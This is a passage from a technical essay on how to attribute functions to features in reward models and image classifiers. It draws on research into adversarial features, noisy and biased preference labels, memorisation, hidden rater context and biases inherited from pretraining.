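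Whether that rise is a success depends on what the makers want. Yang and colleagues treat the final answer as determining the reward, which makes sense if users only need the answer. A teacher who cares about reasoning might not want to give a faulty solution more marks because someone has corrected its last line, and would then see the same 86.6% as a flaw in the model. The researchers made no comparable edits to ordinary conversations, where it is much harder to find one change that everyone agrees should alter the score.

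### Useful patterns that people can't recognise

A feature can help a model do what its makers asked without matching anything they had in mind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They suspected that the changes were altering patterns that do help to classify images, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as flukes.

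Their definitions use a label y, which is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the value f(x) of a feature on image x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst small change it can to each image. Suppose a feature for the shape of the ears has an average of 0.8, which the adversary can reduce by only 0.1, and a feature for a faint texture has an average of 0.2, which the adversary can reduce by 0.5. Both are useful, but only the ear feature is robustly useful, because under attack the texture feature averages −0.3 and points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training uses any feature that helps to predict the label, so it uses both.

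To find out how well a classifier could learn from such non-robust features alone, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new classifier on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

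One version used random new labels, so the visible objects gave almost no information about the label. The other used a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would then learn to call every dog a cat and fail on normal photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
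| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The new classifiers were trained only on images that look mislabelled to people, yet they classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. Other networks can learn these patterns too. The researchers trained five different architectures on the images relabelled by the fixed rule, and the architectures that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples.

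Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with random labels could come from visible features that leaked into the altered images. Such leakage can't explain the results with the fixed rule, where the visible features point to the wrong category. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use such patterns, and classifiers trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. So the 2019 explanation covers only some adversarial examples.

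*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This test is stricter than predicting one set of labels. Failing it wouldn't refute the original result, because a pattern can help tell ten categories apart and be useless for anything else.

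Another line of work concerns how networks store these patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. They found that adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, changes the amount of superposition in small toy models and in the image classifier ResNet18. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the earlier account. Adversarial training causes the network to drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to fit into the same space. In an artificial dataset whose non-robust features were known, the network dropped exactly those features.

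The texture feature is awkward for the view that makers' purposes set a feature's job. If the makers wanted accurate labels on ordinary photographs, the feature's job is to help produce them, and it does. If they wanted a classifier that recognises dogs by what people would call doglike, the feature does not belong in it. A defender can reply that the makers need to state their purpose more carefully. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) makes the related point that scientists usually want to control what they study as well as predict it, so a pattern that predicts well but gives them no control may not be good enough.

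Makers can therefore decide whether they want a feature, sometimes without knowing what it is. Adversarial training removes patterns that small changes can reverse, whether or not anyone can describe them. But makers can't learn what a feature tracks by deciding what they want. A company can decide that useful links must never lower a score, which makes the link feature unwanted in its present form. Its engineers still have to find out whether the feature responds to links or to sales language before they can choose training pairs that will correct it.

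## What a feature is for when the labels are wrong

When the labels are right, a feature that helps a reward model predict them usually also helps it judge answers, as its makers intended. But wrong labels change the weights just as right ones do, so training can keep a feature because it helps predict raters' mistakes. Such a feature does what training kept it for but makes the model worse at judging answers. How often this happens depends less on the number of wrong labels than on whether they follow a pattern.

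### Random errors weaken a preference

Suppose that raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the responses contain. A can end up with the "preferred" label because the rater preferred it and the label stayed, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

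If p is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, p′ is 0.68. A reward model matches these labels when its score gap equals the log-odds, which falls from ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75. The model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin. Subtracting a half from both sides of the formula gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so the direction of the preference stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

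Strong preferences shrink the most. With the same flip rate, a preference of 0.99 becomes 0.794, and the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. Even the strongest preference can't produce a gap above 1.39. Random noise therefore makes it harder to tell how much different features matter, but it doesn't change the direction of their effects.

Experiments mostly agree with this. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses the same noise model on pairs of handwritten digits, where larger digits have higher rewards, with flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell gradually from 0.843 as random noise increased, reaching 0.532 when all the labels were random. Its accuracy on safety stayed at 0.743 or higher in every condition except the fully random one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward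 optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of them with the wrong label, and found the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though its theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons. The wrong labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula, so they were more common when two responses were close in quality.

### Errors with a pattern create one

Suppose that exactly one response flatters the user in each of 1,000 pairs, and that flattery has nothing to do with quality, so the flattering response is the better one in 500 pairs. If raters label every pair correctly, giving weight to flattery does not help a reward model predict the labels. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, 100 errors favour flattery, 100 go against it, and the split stays at 500 to 500.

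The result is different if raters make half as many mistakes but always in the same direction. Suppose they choose the flattering response in 100 of the 500 pairs where it is worse, and never make the opposite mistake. They then choose the flattering response in 600 pairs and reject it in 400. If nothing else in the responses helps to predict the choice, the weight on flattery settles at ln(600/400) ≈ 0.41.

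| Labels | Wrong labels | Pairs won by flattery | Weight of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Random errors | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Errors that favour flattery | 100 | 600 | 0.41 |

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that errors in real preference data follow patterns, and makes the probability of a flipped label depend on the content of the pair instead of using one rate for the whole dataset.

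The flattery feature could have the same response profile in all three rows of the table, but it has a causal role only in the last. That role exists because of the 100 wrong labels, so on the selected-effects view the feature is for predicting a mistake that raters make. Its weight lowers the average loss on the raters' labels from 0.693 to 0.673, but raises it to 0.714 on the correct labels. The makers would call the feature a fault, even though it works when judged by its training history.

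### Links and "I don't know"

The counts behind the link example come from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. The commenter searched for two strings in the training portion of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs. The last column of the table gives the weight that would balance the counts if the responses otherwise scored the same.

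| Text | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response | Share rejected | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% | −1.55 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% | −0.33 |

There is much less reason to penalise "I don't know" than to penalise links, yet the model seems to penalise it heavily. In the pair described earlier, removing the "I don't know" feature raised a response's score by 1.23, nearly four times what we would expect from the counts. The comparison is rough, because the feature may respond to more than those exact words and Riggs and Brinkmann examined the examples it affected most.

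nostalgebraist listed several possibilities for what happens in the 199 pairs where the link rule gives the wrong answer. One is that the model has not learned these pairs and confidently scores the wrong response higher. The link feature would then fail both at what training kept it for and at what the makers wanted, but it would still have its causal role of lowering the score.

Alternatively, the model may rank these pairs correctly because other features outweigh the link feature. The "I don't know" pair looks like an example. The feature lowered the score of the response the rater preferred, but Riggs and Brinkmann had picked pairs with large score gaps, so the model probably ranked this one correctly anyway. The model's makers could tolerate such a feature because the final ranking is right, even though the feature misfired.

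The link feature may also fire weakly, or not at all, on good links. If so, "detects links" was a poor description, and the feature fires under more complicated conditions. This is the only case where all four views would lead to nearly the same answer, because the feature would respond to bad links, lower their score, persist because it does so, and do roughly what the makers wanted. Finally, the SAE may have missed the features that matter in these pairs, which nostalgebraist thought conceivable but unlikely. We would then be assigning a function to the wrong feature, whichever view we used.

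nostalgebraist also pointed out that Riggs and Brinkmann's test prompts were unlike the training data. The model might behave crudely on invented examples and more sensibly on the kind of text it had learned from. Riggs thought this likely for "Thank you. No problem!", which the assistant in the data had, as far as Riggs knew, never said. An effect that shows up only on such text can't be what training kept the feature for, even though it is part of the feature's causal role. Running the model on the 199 pairs would help to decide between these explanations, but Riggs's reply did not report doing so.

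Some of the 199 exceptions may be slips. If 10% of the labels flipped at random, inverting the noise formula shows that raters really preferred the response without the link about (0.825 − 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 91% of the time. About 103 of the exceptions would then be slips, and the rater would have really preferred the response with the link in only the other 96. Nobody knows the actual flip rate, so it isn't clear how many good links the model had a chance to learn from.

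The other 940 labels are also open to doubt. Raters may have rejected those answers because the links were fake, because the answers were bad in other ways, or because they disliked even useful links. The balancing weight is −1.55 whichever reason they had. The feature is a crude version of something the makers wanted if the links were fake, but an accurate record of a bias if raters disliked useful links. Response profiles and ablations can't distinguish these two cases, and the training history can only do so if it includes the raters' reasons.

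### What raters reward

Researchers can learn something about those reasons from the preference data alone. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show whether raters prefer formality. If the responses in some pairs differ in formality, the dataset can measure that preference, and raters express it if formality helps to predict their choices.

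To find the measurable differences, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning. They subtracted one response's list from the other's and trained an SAE on the differences. The SAE had 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active on a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature, and a smaller model tested the descriptions on new pairs. The smaller model's judgements had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the features' activations. The researchers kept only the features that passed a significance test, about 20 of the 32.

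They then estimated how each feature related to raters' choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Raters often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ, an effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of a feature for headings or lists. The table gives some of the results as changes in how often a response wins, with length held constant.

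| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

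The datasets conflict on several points. Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, strongly dislike refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer responses that refuse to help with something violent or illegal. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Companies often mix such datasets, so different parts of the training data could push a single refusal feature's weight in opposite directions, and the final weight would depend partly on how many pairs came from each source.

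The sustainability result is another case where correct labels could teach a model the wrong thing. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

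The SAE features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 vs. 0.716), so a few simple properties explain nearly everything the reward model could predict there. It was much larger on HH-RLHF (0.587 vs. 0.789), the data behind the link feature, so these descriptions leave out most of what a reward model learns from that data.

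Movva and colleagues also used the features to change a reward model. They flipped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which one response most clearly refused a request and the other was unsafe. This raised the accuracy of a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its results in other areas did not change significantly.

Guessing would score 25%, and a model trained on random labels should end up near that level. The starting figure is much lower, so the model must have learned a consistent preference for the answers that the benchmark counts as unsafe. The users' votes were good data about what they liked, and were wrong only by a standard the users had not applied.

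The experiment shows that these labels affected what the reward model preferred. It doesn't show which internal features produced this effect, because the SAE was never run on the reward model's activations. Movva and colleagues also caution that the properties they found may not have caused raters' choices, although a reward model can learn a property that merely correlates with those choices.

### Memorised mistakes

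Label errors that follow no pattern give a network nothing general to learn, but a large network can still fit them by memorising individual examples. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of the images in a training set random wrong labels and trained a network until it reproduced nearly all of them. They then removed the most important channels for a given image, one at a time, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The important channels were scattered across the layers.

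Maini and colleagues then trained networks in which some channels were active for every image and others only for particular images. When they switched off the second group, the network reproduced 3.1% of the wrong labels, down from 99.3%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

Suppose one of these channels exists because a photograph of a frog had the label "truck". Training kept the channel because it made the network classify that photograph as a truck. On the selected-effects view, this is therefore its function, and it succeeds whenever the network misclassifies the frog. That is hard to accept, but it follows from the theory, just as it follows that a drug habit has the function of obtaining the drug. On the makers' view, the channel has no legitimate function. On the causal-role view, it helps the network reproduce its training labels but makes it worse at recognising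 frogs.

Memorisation isn't a reliable sign of error. Switching off the memorising channels also cut accuracy on correctly labelled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images that the network no longer classified as labelled were unusual, ambiguous, or mislabelled in the original dataset. The network may need to memorise an unusual but correctly labelled frog in the same way as a mislabelled one, but its makers would want to remove only the memorisation of the wrong label.

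*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove memorised labels from a network's weights after ordinary training. The method depends on curvature, which is roughly how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Directions used for many examples have high curvature on average across the data. A direction used for one memorised example has low average curvature, because moving the weights along it greatly affects the loss on that example but hardly affects the rest. The researchers trained an image classifier with 10% wrong labels and then removed low-curvature directions from two of its layers.

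| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| True label given for those images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The second row suggests that the network could already recognise most of the mislabelled images, but that memorised answers were overriding this ability. In a language model, however, the same kind of edit reduced arithmetic scores to 66–74% of their original level and damaged the recall of facts, so a part that serves only a few inputs may be doing something the model's developers want.

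Networks often learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), a small network trained with 20% wrong labels gave the true label for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five passes through the data. Memorisation began after 10 to 12 passes, and by the 200th the network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks fitted wrong labels first in arithmetic tasks and digit recognition when every training step used the whole dataset.

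It is unclear how much of this applies to reward models, because none of these experiments tested one. Movva and colleagues trained theirs for a single pass, which probably reduced memorisation of individual pairs, but reward models are much larger than most of these classifiers.

### Raters with different criteria

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received.

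In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. If these customers make up 80% of raters and lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units, the mention is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units on average. But answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so a feature that detects the mention would get a weight of about ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Although every label correctly records what the rater preferred, the feature penalizes mentions of the grant, which is the wrong effect for a company that wants to do the most good for its customers overall.

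Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count, provided there is unlimited data, every pair is equally likely to come up, and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, an average of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, an average of 0.7. The reward model will score B above A, although most raters prefer A to B. Someone who trusted the model's ranking would wrongly conclude that the 60% of labels preferring A to B were errors, when they correctly record what those raters prefer.

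Borda count also shows why random flips are fairly harmless. They change every response's count from c to (1 − 2ε)c + ε, which keeps the order the same as long as ε is below a half. The paper also proves that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to the value of every response, the model's ranking matches the ranking by average value. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because income affects the value of some answers and not others. In general, no method can recover average value from comparisons alone, since a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares.

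HH-RLHF also has a hidden context. Annotators chose the more helpful response in about half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the rest, but the combined data don't show which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and on ordinary questions about helpfulness.

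| Training labels | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They also trained models that predict a range of possible values for each response instead of a single score. From these they calculated that the text of the response could explain 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that something outside the text was affecting the labels, and the method detected this without any information about the two sets of instructions. In one version of the model, scoring each response by the low end of its range cut the share of harmful answers preferred from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness.

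A refusal feature trained on these data could have two opposite selected effects, one from each half of the data. The 165 to 230 split for "I don't know" may have a similar origin, if annotators disliked the phrase in ordinary answers but liked it as a reply to dangerous requests. Counting the phrase separately in each half would be an easy way to check.

### Which labels are errors

A rater who clicks the wrong answer by accident mislabels their own preference. If a rater prefers a false answer because they believe it, the label matches their preference, but they are wrong about the facts. The LMArena users who voted against refusals were wrong only by a safety standard. The high-income customers weren't wrong about anything, though their labels may be a poor guide to what the company wants.

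We have to choose between these standards on the makers' view, but not on the selected-effects view, since all the labels affected training. The makers' purpose, "accurate labels", is too vague to determine which standard to use.

Automatic tools for finding label errors also depend on a standard, which isn't always obvious. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the tool Cleanlab on five datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of a dataset based on Reddit votes, but less than 7% of each of the others. The HH-RLHF total was 321,600 items, about twice the number of pairs, which suggests that the tool assessed each response separately. If so, it could flag a mediocre answer that beat a terrible one, even though the rater had chosen correctly, so these percentages are probably not ordinary error rates.

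Pan and colleagues' own method trains a reward model while leaving out examples whose labels disagree with those of similar responses. They tested it by treating the original labels of three datasets as correct and flipping up to 20% of them at random. Comparing the labels of similar responses is a sensible way to find random errors, because most of the labels around a wrong one will be right. If raters share a bias, though, the biased labels are the majority and the correct ones look like mistakes. On the link data, such a method might discard many of the 199 pairs in which the rater preferred the response with a link, and so increase the penalty on useful links.

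## What training history shows about a feature

Training can keep one feature in a reward model because it helps predict raters' choices, and keep another only because it failed to remove it. The two features can still have the same causal role in the finished model, and the final weights don't show why each one is there.

### Leftovers and side effects

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticises the habit of explaining a network from its finished state alone. Some of the structures that researchers find may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they helped early in training but no longer do. Others may be side effects that never helped. Saphra accepts that simple claims, such as that a neuron fires on a certain property, can be made without studying the training history, but claims about what the network relies on often require it.

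In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that many neurons in image classifiers fire strongly for a single category, such as cats, but that classifiers do better when researchers prevent these neurons from developing. A neuron's strong response to one category therefore doesn't show that the classifier needs it.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) measured how selective each channel of ResNet-50 was for a single category. A channel's score is its average activation on the category that activates it most, minus its average on all the others, divided by the sum of the two averages. A channel that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, fell over the next few passes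 and then levelled off. After training, removing the most selective channels from these layers did less damage than removing channels at random.

The researchers then trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity in those layers. A strong penalty from the start significantly reduced accuracy. The same penalty did almost no harm if it began after the first pass, and a weak one made little difference whenever it began. So Saphra's example holds for mild or late suppression, but the network seems to need selective neurons at the beginning of training. Ranadive and colleagues don't know why, but they speculate that the neurons provide crude shortcuts while the network is still simple enough for later layers to use them directly.

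If a feature's function depends on recent selection, these neurons no longer have the function of picking out a category, much as penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flying. They may still have other functions. For example, a channel that fires mostly on cats could contribute information about fur texture that helps the network recognize many animals, and the selectivity score would not show this.

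Saphra also doubts that ablating parts of a finished network can establish what a feature is for, because other parts may have adapted to a feature left over from earlier in training. Suppose an old feature adds 1 to the score of every response with a list, and a newer feature subtracts 1 to compensate. Removing only the old feature lowers those scores by 1, which suggests that the model prefers lists, but removing both features leaves the scores unchanged.

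Researchers can avoid this problem by intervening during training. Saphra and several co-authors did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), a study of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads, the components that move information between words, link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. This structure appeared abruptly during training, and the model's accuracy on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards. The researchers then trained more models with a term in the loss that discouraged or encouraged the structure. The table gives their results after 100,000 steps.

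| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The second row is good evidence that the structure isn't just a leftover, although the penalty may also have blocked other useful information passing between related words. The last row suggests that the structure competes with some other useful strategy early on, but the benefit of briefly suppressing it disappeared in longer runs.

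Saphra also recommends comparing many runs that differ only in their random starting weights, to see whether a structure and an ability vary together. In this case, runs with more grammatical attention were no better at language modelling, perhaps because the model needs only a certain amount of such attention. A researcher who relied on that comparison would have missed the structure's importance.

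### What a reward model inherits

Reward models are built from language models that first learn to predict text and are then trained to predict preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of what a model learns in the first stage survives the second. They had ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to 54 prompts. The prompts were variously worded requests, half for the best thing in the world and half for the worst.

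The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", relate to individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", relate to bonds with others. For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts.

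The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). They were also relative, because even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33) among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

Several developers had made these reward models with different data and methods, and those differences, rather than the base model, could have caused the split. Christian and colleagues therefore checked the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words, both before and after training to follow instructions.

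To find the words on which two models differ most, the researchers used the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the score is 0.44. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would ever say. A word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a large log ratio, 6.9, but its score is only about 0.0000035. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came out at the Llama end of the list. "Love" came out at the Gemma end, beaten only by a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the researchers tried.

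The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model came to favour words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model words such as "families", but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs on a second dataset, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and roughly 100,000 or more pairs were needed to overcome most of it.

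A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs and may have widened. Its gaps with both other models remained after training on more than 100,000 pairs from the second dataset.

These experiments show that the base model affects the scores, but they may overstate how well the effect survives training. They used LoRA, which learns a small correction to the existing weights, and training all the weights might have erased more of it. One-word answers are also unusual in preference data. If the labels rarely compare an answer about freedom with an equally good one about love, they provide little signal for changing how the model ranks those words.

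### What an inherited feature is for

All of this evidence comes from scores. Christian and colleagues did not look for the features responsible, which they note would require interpretability tools. But their results raise the question of whether any feature that a reward model inherits takes on a new function when the reward head starts to use it.

A feature inherited from a base model has a selected effect in the reward model if preference training kept its connection to the score because that connection helped to predict raters' choices. But the head may pick up an inherited feature by accident. Suppose training on the labels makes the head read the direction w = (1, 0), which in both base models stands for a helpful answer. In one base model, the feature for freedom points along (0.3, 0.95), so each unit of it adds 0.3 to the score. In the other, it points along (−0.1, 0.99), so each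 unit subtracts 0.1. Neither effect helped to predict a label, so the feature has a causal role in both reward models but no selected effect in either. It helped the base models predict words, which the reward models no longer do.

This is only one possible explanation of the results, and nobody has tested it. If it is right, the preference for "Freedom" is a side effect of reusing a language model rather than something training selected.

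Checkpoints can distinguish features that look identical at the end of training. Suppose two features each add 0.5 to the score of a finished reward model. One feature's contribution rose from 0 to 0.5 because it helped predict the labels. The other's fell from 0.9 to 0.5 because it made the predictions worse, and training ended before it reached 0. Ablation gives the same result for both, but only the first feature's function is to raise the score. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models at first shrank like the second feature's contribution, but it then stopped shrinking while training continued, which suggests that the remaining gap hardly affected the loss.

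### Long-lived features

No comparable study follows individual features through preference training, but Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed them through the pretraining of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate SAE on each of four layers at seven checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature counted as long-lived if it remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. The smaller model had 51 such features and the larger had 49, and most were present by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

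Stecher and colleagues use "function" to mean a feature's firing pattern, not what the feature is for. Their claim that function comes before direction means that a feature's firing pattern settles early, while its direction in activation space keeps changing.

To test whether the long-lived features matter, the researchers ablated all of them at once, across all four layers, and measured how much the model's loss rose. They did the same for two comparison groups of about the same size. Features in the first group were equally broad at the end of training, meaning their activity covered that of many narrower features, but they had not been stable for as long. Features in the second group fired about as often but did not cover any others.

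| Features ablated | Rise in loss, 160M (95% interval) | Rise in loss, 410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but shorter-lived | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Covering no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 means the model's probability for the correct next token typically falls to about 41% of what it was. In the larger model, the long-lived features clearly mattered more than either comparison group. In the smaller one, the intervals for the first two rows overlap, so the advantage of long life over breadth is uncertain. Breadth is also an unreliable guide to importance, because in the larger model the features that covered no others mattered more than the broad, shorter-lived ones. The paper describes the ablation in one place as setting activations to zero and in another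 as replacing them with their average, so it is unclear exactly what the ablation did.

Nearly all of the effect in the smaller model came from features that are hard to describe. Many of the 19 features with poor descriptions respond to fragments of characters and encoding errors. Ablating these 19 raised the loss by 0.91, though the interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55), while ablating the 32 features with good descriptions raised it by 0.001. Someone who studied only the long-lived features with good descriptions would have missed nearly all of the effect.

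In another test, the researchers reset each long-lived feature's direction to what it was at step 1,000 and left the rest of the final model alone. This raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the features did. They conclude that most of the features' importance comes from the later adjustment of their directions. Later layers had also changed and would no longer process the old directions correctly, which makes the result less surprising. But it still suggests that a feature's causal role can change a great deal while its response profile stays the same.

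Persisting through training is not enough to give a feature a function. About a third of the long-lived features were already weakly active in the randomly initialized network, before training had selected anything. It is also hard to predict which features will survive. A simple classifier that used only activity at step 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.80 in the smaller model, but only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest were long-lived.

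### Early features can look too important

A feature that a network learns early may also account for more of the variance in its activations, whether or not it matters more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), using networks trained on tasks whose correct answers they controlled. One network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. The easy task was to copy one input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The network eventually did both perfectly, and each property contributed to exactly one output.

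The easy property nevertheless accounted for much more of the variation in the network's activations. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, which matched the easy property and showed almost no sign of the hard one. Teaching the network the hard task first narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared only when the researchers also counted all the different ways the network could represent the four inputs. Learning order therefore explained only part of the gap. In some image networks, however, shape accounted for the most variation even though they learned it more slowly than colour.

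An SAE learns to reproduce as much of the variation in a layer as it can, so it may find features learned early in training more easily than those learned late. If the same bias applies to reward models, inherited features could dominate an SAE's dictionary while a small feature learned late accounts for much of the reward model's ability to predict raters' choices. Links are also much easier to detect than bad arguments, which would make a link feature more prominent regardless of its importance.

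### Tracing a feature to its training examples

Checkpoints show when a feature changed, but not which labels changed it. The direct way to find out is to remove some examples, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive to do for every example. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. Let θ be the trained weights, L(z) the loss on training example z, and m any number we can compute from the model, such as a feature's average effect on the score. The estimated effect on m of adding another copy of z is

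I(z, m) = −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

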